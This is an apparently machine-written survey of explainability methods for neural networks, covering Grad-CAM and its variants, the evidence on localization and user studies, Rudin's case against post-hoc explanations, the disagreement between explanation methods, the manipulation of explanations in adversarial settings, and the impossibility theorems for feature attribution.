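Suppose the small network above had this design, with learned weights of 2 and −0.8. The maps average 1.5 and 2.25, so the "cat" score is 2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 2.25 = 1.2. CAM's heatmap has the values 8, −2.4, 3.2 and −4, which add up to 4.8, or four times the score.

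For the same network, Grad-CAM's gradients are 0.5 throughout map 1 and −0.2 throughout map 2. Each is a quarter of the map's learned weight because each map has four positions. These are the weights from the table, and before the ReLU they give heatmap values of 2.0, −0.6, 0.8 and −1.0, each a quarter of CAM's. Scaling the heatmap for display removes this constant factor, so the only remaining difference is the ReLU.

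In such a network, the values before the ReLU add up exactly to the class score: 2.0 − 0.6 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 1.2. This is a strong argument that the map describes what the network computed, at least at the level of the final grid, though each cell of that grid depends on a wide area of the original image. The ReLU also removes the negative values, so the finished heatmap shows the 2.8 in favour of "cat" but not the 1.6 against it.

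In other networks, more non-linear layers follow the feature maps, and the values need not add up to the score. Selvaraju and colleagues describe their weights as a partial linearization, that is, a linear approximation of those later layers. The mathematical case for Grad-CAM is therefore weaker for the networks it was designed to add than for those CAM could already explain.

Extending the method to those networks was still useful, because CAM could explain them only after someone replaced their last layers and retrained them, which usually made them less accurate. Zhou and colleagues report that the share of images whose top label was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for one version of VGG. For AlexNet, an older network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

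### Guided Grad-CAM and later variants

Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap can show that the cat mattered, but not why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind of cat. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, an existing method that works on individual pixels. Guided backpropagation carries the gradient of the class score back to the input image. At each ReLU, it keeps only positive gradients, and only where the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. This produces a sharp picture of edges and textures, but one that is almost identical for "cat" and "dog".

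Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the heatmap and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation image. This removes the dog and leaves the cat's stripes, ears and eyes. But that detail comes from guided backpropagation, which barely distinguishes one class from another, so visible stripes are weak evidence that stripes led to the label "tiger cat". Randomization tests, which check whether a map changes when the network's weights do, later gave more reason for caution.

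Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Grad-CAM++* that Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients favours patterns that cover a large area. In their example, three feature maps respond at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 positions, so Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smaller patterns fade, so if a picture contains several dogs, some may disappear from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted average of the positive gradients to give large and small patterns similar importance.

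Transformers, the other common design for image networks, process an image as a sequence of patches. So adaptations of Grad-CAM arrange the patches' values back into a grid and treat them as feature maps.

### Tests of locating objects

Much of the original evidence concerns whether the heatmap lands on the right object. In the ImageNet localization challenge, a system has to name the main object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues used a network that had not been trained to draw boxes. They kept the parts of its heatmap above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece.

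With one guess per image, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 had an error rate of 56.51%, compared with 57.20% for CAM, 61.12% for a method based on pixel gradients, and 70.92% for c-MWP.

Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM comes from more accurate labels, not from better boxes. An answer counts only if both the label and the box are right, and the retrained CAM network mislabeled 33.40% of images, against 30.38% for the original VGG-16. Among the images with a correct label, Grad-CAM drew an acceptable box for about 62% and CAM for about 64%. CAM also did better with five guesses per image. Grad-CAM therefore seems to locate objects about as well as CAM, without reducing the network's accuracy.

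The pointing game is a simpler test that counts a hit if the hottest point of the map lies on the named object. This version doesn't penalise a method for producing a confident map for an absent object. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore made maps for the network's five most likely classes and let a method reject a class if its map was too weak. Correctly rejecting an absent object also counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP scored 60.30%.

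These tests establish that the maps are specific to a class and usually fall on the right object. They can't establish faithfulness, because they assume that the network used the object. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes two problems with this assumption. If the network relied on something else, a map that marks the object passes even though it is wrong. The network may also have used the object while the map marks something else, and a person can't tell that the map is at fault. A faithful heatmap for the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow would mark the snow, and so it would fail the pointing game.

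### Agreement with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, by covering parts of 2,510 photographs and recording how much the class score changed. They ranked the parts of each photograph by this change and compared the ranking with the one from the heatmap. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

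| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

The Grad-CAM paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods. Grad-CAM had the best correlations of the methods compared, but the comparison did not include LIME, and all of the correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.254 means that one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

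Occlusion is an imperfect standard, so a weak correlation with it does not prove that the heatmaps are wrong. Covering one patch tests whether the decision would change without that patch, so it can miss two patches when either alone is enough for the decision, as with income and the guarantor. The covered image may also be unlike anything in the training data. Still, this was the only direct measurement of faithfulness in the original work, and it supports Grad-CAM much less than the tests of location do.

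Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept the parts of the image that the heatmap marked, dimmed the rest and measured how far the network's confidence in its original label fell. On ImageNet, the average fall was 46.56% for Grad-CAM and 36.84% for Grad-CAM++. This comparison favours maps that cover more of the picture, since a map that marked everything equally would cause no fall. The researchers also counted how often the network became more confident after the change. This happened more often with Grad-CAM++ on ImageNet, but more often with Grad-CAM on a second dataset (21.43% of images against 18.96%).

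### Crowdworkers and the class shown

Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two studies with people, both using Guided Grad-CAM rather than the plain heatmap. In one, 43 crowdworkers saw maps for photographs containing exactly two kinds of object, such as a person and a horse, and said which of the two each map depicted. The study covered 90 combinations of image and class, and nine people rated each map. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone.

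The short version of *Grad-CAM* explains that the workers chose between the two objects in the photograph, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Guided backpropagation was therefore no better than guessing. Guided Grad-CAM was about 11 percentage points better than guessing, but people still misread nearly four in ten of its maps.

This kind of test remains common. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 participants a heatmap beside a partly masked image and asked them to name the object, with Grad-CAM as one of four methods. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which class a heatmap was about. Such tests measure whether people can read a heatmap, but a readable heatmap may still misrepresent what drove the network's decision.

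In the other original study, 54 crowdworkers compared VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet. They saw a map from each network for images that both had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that explanations help people trust the better model. The workers did prefer the better network without seeing it make fewer mistakes. However, guided backpropagation alone produced most of the effect, even though its maps failed the naming test. The workers may therefore have been responding to how clear the maps looked.

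Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked 13 people without a background in the field to compare Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on 250 images. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM received 56.08, and the remaining 84.23 went to "same". Participants chose the map that best described the object, which measures plausibility, although the researchers present the result as evidence of greater trust in the model. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) is more explicit that it measures agreement with human perception. Its participants marked the parts of a painting they considered relevant and then ranked seven kinds of heatmap, including Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

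### Doctors and nurses

The most persuasive example in the original Grad-CAM paper is a network that had learned a stereotype. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images.

In a network trained to tell doctors from nurses, Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors, kept each class the same size and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%, and the maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

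Here the heatmaps suggested a cause, the researchers acted on it, and the network improved as they expected. This is better evidence than a map that merely looks right, but it is one case without a comparison group. Balancing the training pictures would probably have helped even without the heatmaps, and a simple count would have revealed the imbalance. The maps also marked only the face, and the researchers needed the pattern of errors to infer that the network was using it to judge gender.

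### The cat, the dog and the airliner

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM on an adversarial image, one altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. The photograph showed a cat and a dog. VGG-16 labelled the altered photograph "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999 and gave "tiger cat" a probability of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer", the breed of dog, still marked the right animals, which the researchers describe as robustness to adversarial noise.

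In one sense that is right, because Grad-CAM works from the score before softmax. Given the probabilities here, the score for "airliner" was about 37 points higher than the score for "tiger cat". The network may have detected the cat much as before, while the score for "airliner" rose above the score for "tiger cat". A map that still marks the cat could then accurately show the evidence for "cat".

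But the network's decision was "airliner", and neither map explains it. Someone who saw only the cat map would probably think the network had recognised a cat. They couldn't tell from the heatmap how strong the evidence was, because scaling removes that information. In the worked example, values of 2.0 and 0.8 become 1 and 0.4, but values of 0.002 and 0.0008 would produce the same heatmap.

A map for "airliner" would at least address the actual decision. Selvaraju and colleagues did compare maps when they studied ordinary mistakes, such as a photograph of a volcano that VGG-16 had labelled "sandbar". The "sandbar" map marked the foreground and the "volcano" map marked the volcano, which makes the mistake easier to understand. A heatmap of a class therefore explains a decision only if the network chose that class, though a map of the runner-up often helps too.

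### Later studies with users

Later researchers tested whether heatmaps help people perform a task. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users to decide whether a network had labelled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence score, and most groups also saw one kind of explanation. The network had labelled a third of the pictures correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third, and the rest were adversarial images.

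As an unusual control, the study showed one group heatmaps from a program that highlights the most prominent object in any picture and has no access to the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training pictures with the predicted label. Another method, Extremal Perturbation, searches for the set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest score.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
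|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Prominent object, without the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on this mix of pictures. The result was more favourable when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest to match ImageNet as a whole. The network alone then scored 80.79%, users with only confidence scores reached 84.79%, and the best heatmap group reached 88.77%. But users of the object highlighter beat the network alone by a similar margin, so much of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the main object, which requires no information about the classifier.

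Eleven machine-learning researchers took the same test. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%, and the six who used similar pictures averaged 76.67%. The groups are tiny, but their scores give no sign that expertise makes the heatmaps more useful.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether heatmaps that locate objects well lead to better decisions. For Grad-CAM, the correlation between the pointing-game result and users' accuracy was 0.21 on ImageNet and negligible on the dog breeds.

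People can judge whether a label is right partly by knowing what is in the picture. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) instead tested whether people had learned how a network behaves. Its 1,150 participants studied a few of the network's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted the network's output for new pictures without heatmaps. The network got half of the wolf and husky examples wrong, so participants could not succeed just by recognising the animal.

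The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on a network that told wolves from huskies by their background, the best result of the six methods. By the last round, Grad-CAM users predicted 84.1% of outputs correctly, against 62.9% for people without explanations. Grad-CAM scored 1.10 on a leaf classification task, not a statistically significant gain. It scored 0.90 on a network that confused two species of fox, where none of the six methods helped.

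Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the important features are but not what they are. The location is enough if the network relied on the background, as with the wolves, but not if it compares the ears of two similar foxes, because a red patch over an ear doesn't show whether its shape, size or colour mattered. In support of this, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. The doctor and nurse case fits this pattern, since it was already informative to see that the map highlighted the face instead of the coat.

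Heatmaps may also draw people's attention away from features that have no single location. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps cited legs, tails and outlines more often as reasons for a classification, and the background and colour less often, than participants who did not see them. A heatmap is poorly suited to showing that a network relies on the overall colour of a picture.

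Müller's review covers 68 user studies of heatmaps for image networks, including Grad-CAM. Some found benefits, but many found no effect, and some found that heatmaps made people perform worse. Benefits were more common when people had to understand the network, for instance by predicting its output, than when they had to classify an image with its help. Heatmaps usually helped people understand the network only when its prediction was wrong, and usually helped them classify images only when its prediction was right. In some classification studies, heatmaps led people to accept the network's mistakes. The choice of heatmap method made surprisingly little difference.

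## The case against post-hoc explanations, and the case for limited use

User studies measure what people can do with an explanation. Critics object, more basically, that a post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the model and that the reader has no way of finding out.

### Why a simpler account must sometimes be wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black box models "must be wrong". By a black box she means a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. An explanation that always matched the black box would be the same model, and nobody would need the original, so any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If an explanation method agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and someone who sees a single explanation cannot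 tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

An explanation can agree with a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model made them. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. A judge who read that a defendant "is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would be misled about the calculation, even though the statement accurately describes the pattern of predictions.

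Rudin thinks this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with other inputs. She would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

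Her argument works best against the kind of explanation she defines, a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. A local explanation can describe much less of that behaviour, so it can be both simple and correct. In the lender example, "applicants with sufficient income are approved" is simpler than the full rule because it leaves out guarantors, and it is true of every applicant it covers. This does not answer the race example, though. A rule can predict the model's output perfectly within its scope and still name a feature that the model never used, and whether anchors do this is a separate question.

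Rudin also argues that a true explanation can leave out too much. In her example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost identical. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct class, which hides this problem.

Even a good explanation leaves other problems. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge has to account for it separately, and may not know that it is missing. COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs. If each input has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A post-hoc explanation would be based on the mistyped form, so it could describe the calculation accurately without revealing the error.

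### The supposed cost in accuracy

Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can read directly. She calls the usual objection, that such models must be less accurate, a myth, particularly for structured data (tables of meaningful features such as income or number of arrests).

One of her examples is a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimising:

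share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this kind are computationally hard, though CORELS solved this one in under a minute.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead submitted an additive model, which sums separate terms so that each term's contribution is visible. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and black-box entries, and her team won a prize.

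She also thinks comparisons on a fixed dataset understate the value of a readable model. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data.

She explains these results with the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict a given dataset about equally well. Finite data is usually not enough to identify one best model. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a reason to look for an accurate interpretable model but does not guarantee that one exists.

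*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) and *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) also criticize post-hoc explanations. Both papers are mainly about explanations, but they report the accuracy of simple and complex models as well.

| Dataset and source | Linear or logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
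|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS risk group, Krishna and colleagues | 84% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| German credit, Krishna and colleagues | 74% | 75% | 69% | 70% |
| German credit, Bordt and colleagues | 74% | – | 76% | – |
| Diabetes, Bordt and colleagues | 71% | 74% | – | – |

No complex model beats the simple one by more than three points. But the datasets are small. Krishna and colleagues tested the German credit models on only 200 applicants, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance. The figures are consistent with Rudin's claim but don't establish it for a large lender with millions of records.

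There is also evidence that interpretable models can perform worse. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance where high-order interactions dominate, meaning the effect of one feature depends on several others. Additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. A combination of many decision trees is much more accurate than a single tree, but harder to read.

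Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines, a modern form of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best on regression tasks, where the model predicts a number. The comparison is mainly among interpretable methods, so it can't show what a lender would lose by giving up black boxes, but it suggests that some apparent losses from interpretability come from choosing a weak interpretable method. The sparsest models also took significantly longer to train, consistent with Rudin's admission that interpretable models can take more effort.

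The case is weaker for images. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in this area and that it is harder to say what an interpretable image model would be. Her example is a network with a prototype layer, which learns typical parts of each class during training, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network measures how closely parts of a new picture resemble these prototypes, then adds up the weighted similarities to reach a label. The prototypes and weights are part of the calculation, so an explanation based on them is not post-hoc. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues built them from.

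However, a deep network still computes the similarities. A person can see that it matched one bird's head to another, but not whether shape or colour produced the match.

Interpretable models also do not settle which reasons a person should receive. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes additive models that have similar accuracy but show noticeably different patterns, for example in how they predict demand for rental bicycles. Each model faithfully shows how it calculates its own predictions, but a refused loan applicant might have received different reasons, or a different decision, if the lender had chosen another equally accurate model.

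Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators forbid a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal is that anyone introducing a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She allows that a high-stakes decision might need a black box, though she has not yet found such a case. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) doubt that a black box is ever necessary. The evidence best supports the weaker proposal, because the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies between datasets and developers can measure it. The evidence also makes her argument stronger against using Anchors to justify a black-box credit model than against using Grad-CAM on an image network.

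### When methods disagree

A lender that keeps its black-box model still has to choose a method to explain it. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies about this choice. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. By this they meant that the methods disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order or in which direction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They did not count differing scores as conflict, since 24 of them considered scores from different methods incomparable.

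Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Suppose two methods each list the four most important features behind a loan approval:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income, in favour | Income, in favour |
| 2 | Debts, against | Debts, in favour |
| 3 | Guarantor, in favour | Age, in favour |
| 4 | Age, in favour | Guarantor, in favour |

The measures then give these results:

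| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features on both lists | 4/4 |
| Rank agreement | Share on both lists at the same rank | 2/4 |
| Sign agreement | Share on both lists with the same direction | 3/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and direction | 1/4 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 5/6 |

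Two explanations can agree completely by one measure and hardly at all by another, so any claim about how often methods disagree has to include the measure used.

The experiments covered LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, but neither Anchors nor Grad-CAM. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, which means that they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Some pairs consistently agreed, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 features instead of seven.

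Explanation methods disagreed more on text. Krishna and colleagues took a network that sorted news articles by topic and compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the words appeared at the same rank on both lists.

For images, agreement between the methods depended on whether they scored patches or pixels. LIME and SHAP scored whole patches of a photograph and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001. Much of the apparent disagreement over images may therefore come from scoring pixels, which are too small to mean anything on their own.

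Bordt and colleagues found similar conflicts when they used four methods to explain one person's predicted income. SHAP gave a large role to age, while a counterfactual method gave the largest role to capital gains.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient-times-input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition favor plausible explanations, so they would tend to miss an unexpected flaw in the model.

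Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way of deciding, and 14% tried to measure how well each explanation matched the model. The paper's much-quoted figure of 86% combines the first two groups, which total 12 people.

Explanations can disagree without being false. For the applicant with both income and a guarantor, the gradients were zero while the Shapley values were positive, and each correctly answered a different question. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. This would help a specialist, but a loan applicant who reads "income mattered most" is unlikely to know which of several questions that sentence answers.

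Another response is to reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that developers normally train networks for accuracy alone, and proposes adding agreement between explanation methods to the training objective. This could produce models that are easier to explain. But the added objective changes the model, so it cannot settle which explanation of the old model was right. Two methods can also agree on the same mistake.

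### Explanations between opposed parties

Being free to choose an explanation method helps a developer who wants to find a fault, but it is a problem when the person choosing would prefer that nobody find one. Bordt and colleagues call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial. Debugging and scientific research are usually cooperative. A loan refusal is adversarial, because the applicant may want to contest the decision and the bank wants it to stand.

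They argue that reputation offers little protection here. An adviser who expects to be consulted again has a reason to explain honestly, since a bad explanation would reduce trust later. A refused applicant may deal with the bank only once and usually cannot test what it says.

The bank has several choices to make, and each can change the explanation:

- **The method.** LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations may each point to different features.
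- **The settings.** Counterfactual methods, for example, need a definition of which changes count as small. For a typical black box trained on the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.
- **The model.** On the diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest gave the same prediction for 94% of patients. Their SHAP explanations could still differ considerably for a patient on whom they agreed.
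- **The reference data.** A different reference group can shift almost all of SHAP's credit from one feature to another.

Shapley values depend on the reference data, as the lender's rule shows. The refused applicant has neither sufficient income nor a guarantor. If the lender compares this person with someone who has sufficient income but no guarantor, the Shapley value is −1 for income and 0 for the guarantor. If the comparison is with someone who has a guarantor but insufficient income, the values are swapped. Both calculations are correct, but each attributes the refusal entirely to a different factor.

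In this example the lender misleads by being selective and doesn't have to state anything false. Counterfactuals can mislead in the same way. "You would have received the loan with a higher income" may be true, but so may many other statements that the lender left out. Researchers have also repeatedly shown that a model's owners can deliberately manipulate its explanations.

Bordt and colleagues argue against relying on an independent examiner to check the explanations, because even a basic check requires the examiner to run the model on chosen inputs. An examiner who can do that should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for instance by comparing its approval rates for different groups on data the examiner chooses. Access to the source code and training data would allow more checks, but the examiner still couldn't verify that the lender chose the "correct" explanation, because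 several reasonable methods give different answers.

A regulator could remove some of the lender's freedom by fixing the explanation method, its settings and the reference group in advance. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out clearly unsuitable methods and that good default settings sometimes exist. But the lender would still choose the model, often from many equally accurate ones. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, though they say they know of no research on them in adversarial settings.

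Their experiments use tabular data and do not include Anchors. An anchor is easier to check than a list of weights, because an examiner who can run the model can measure the rule's precision. But the lender would choose the perturbation distribution, and that choice can remove a condition from the rule, as in the earlier example with rare guarantors, so Anchors gives the lender a similar freedom to select an explanation.

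### The impossibility theorems

Even an honest lender with a fixed method may be unable to tell an applicant what to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result of this kind for attribution methods with two properties, which they call completeness and linearity. For a model f and an input x:

complete: the features' credits add up to f(x) − the average of f over the reference inputs

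linear: if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature's credit depends only on its own term

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

The theorem concerns how the model's output changes when one feature moves a small distance, up to δ, from its current value. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously within that range and that some of the reference data lies outside it. It also assumes that the model could be any function from a rich class, which must include functions that behave in a chosen way inside the range and consist of a few straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this last condition.

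A case with a single feature shows the idea. Two models score a loan applicant by income, and the reference is a person who earns $20,000:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (reference) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $45,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $50,000 (applicant) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $55,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Any complete method gives income a credit of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in both models, yet a small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. The credit depends on the difference between the model's outputs at $20,000 and $50,000, while the applicant needs to know what happens just above $50,000. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend the construction to models with many features.

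They state the conclusion as a limit on any test that uses only the credits. Suppose someone tries to tell rising models from falling ones. Specificity is the probability of correctly answering "rising", and sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering "falling", each for the least favourable model of that kind. Then:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss also reaches 1, with 0.5 for each, so the credits guarantee nothing better than guessing. The same limit applies to deciding whether a model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured risk to survival. The theorem shows that the values alone could not support this conclusion, though it may still be correct.

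The theorem concerns the worst case, and real models may be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case. They proved that, for one very simple family of curves, the sign of the credit gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time on average. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and compared the methods' results with the networks' actual behaviour. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they describe the model near the input. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, no method did much better than guessing.

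Knowing more about the model can also allow conclusions that the theorem otherwise rules out. If the lender had forced the score never to fall as income rises, model B would be impossible. Rudin recommends this kind of constraint, so the two criticisms lead to the same remedy here.

The theorem does not cover Anchors or Grad-CAM. Anchors returns a rule, not credits that can be added up. Grad-CAM's values don't always add up to the class score. In a CAM-type network they do before the ReLU, but they belong to cells of an internal grid rather than to input features, and Grad-CAM does not compare the input with a reference. The experiments also left them out. Both methods may still be unreliable for other reasons.

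The theorem concerns what people can infer from SHAP's output, and SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's conditions. Summaries often make the theorem sound broader. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

A later result does apply to Anchors. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be. They prove that anchors and SHAP explanations are not informative about decision trees in general, and that gradients and counterfactuals are not informative about differentiable functions, a class that includes many neural networks.

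How much an anchor reveals also depends on what people already know. Suppose they know the lender's rule must be one of four: income alone, a guarantor alone, either, or both. For an applicant who has neither, Anchors returns an anchor with two conditions only if the model accepts either one, because under the other three rules a single missing requirement guarantees refusal. Someone who sees a two-condition anchor can therefore identify the lender's rule. Günther and colleagues likewise derive conditions under which explanations become informative, so their result rules out a method that can explain any model, but it doesn't rule out every use of an anchor.

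*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of strongly correlated features. Suppose a bank records both salary and monthly deposits, and two equally accurate models rely on different ones. No ranking of the two features can be faithful to both models and also stay the same when the bank switches between them, so the only way to avoid the conflict is to leave them unranked. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a ranking as a fact about borrowers in general, but it is less serious for explaining one decision by one fixed model, because that ranking doesn't have to stay the same across models.

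### Explanations as hypotheses to test

Supporters of limited use accept most of these criticisms. They treat an explanation as a hypothesis about the model that someone has to test before relying on it. If a heatmap highlights the snow behind a wolf, for example, the developer runs the network on images of wolves on grass and huskies on snow. The hypothesis was right if the predicted labels follow the background. Otherwise, the developer discards the explanation and keeps the test result.

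Several authors already discussed hold some version of this view. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to establish how faithful a method is for a particular model and purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging, validation and verification, though it takes no position on their wider value. Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to adversarial situations and consider post-hoc explanations useful for debugging and scientific discovery. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it.

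Even Rudin concedes that post-hoc explanations can help reveal a model's flaws. She discusses a medical network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images. The word described the equipment, not the patient's condition. She writes that the problem would have been noticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". She also accepts black boxes in early research, for instance to find out what level of accuracy is possible.

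If a direct test settles the matter, the explanation may seem unnecessary, as Bordt and colleagues say of their examiner. But that examiner already knows what to look for, such as different treatment of men and women. A developer looking for an unknown flaw may face hundreds of inputs, and testing them all together is expensive. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate the number of model runs needed to detect, at least 90% of the time and without false alarms, whether a 5% change in some features can move the output by more than 1%. They assume that the output never changes faster than the input. Ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, need roughly 20,000 runs. By their formula for a single feature, five runs are enough:

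chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)⁵ = 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

A post-hoc method can be worth using for debugging even if it is often wrong. A correct explanation can save a great deal of testing, while checking a wrongly suspected cause takes only a few runs.

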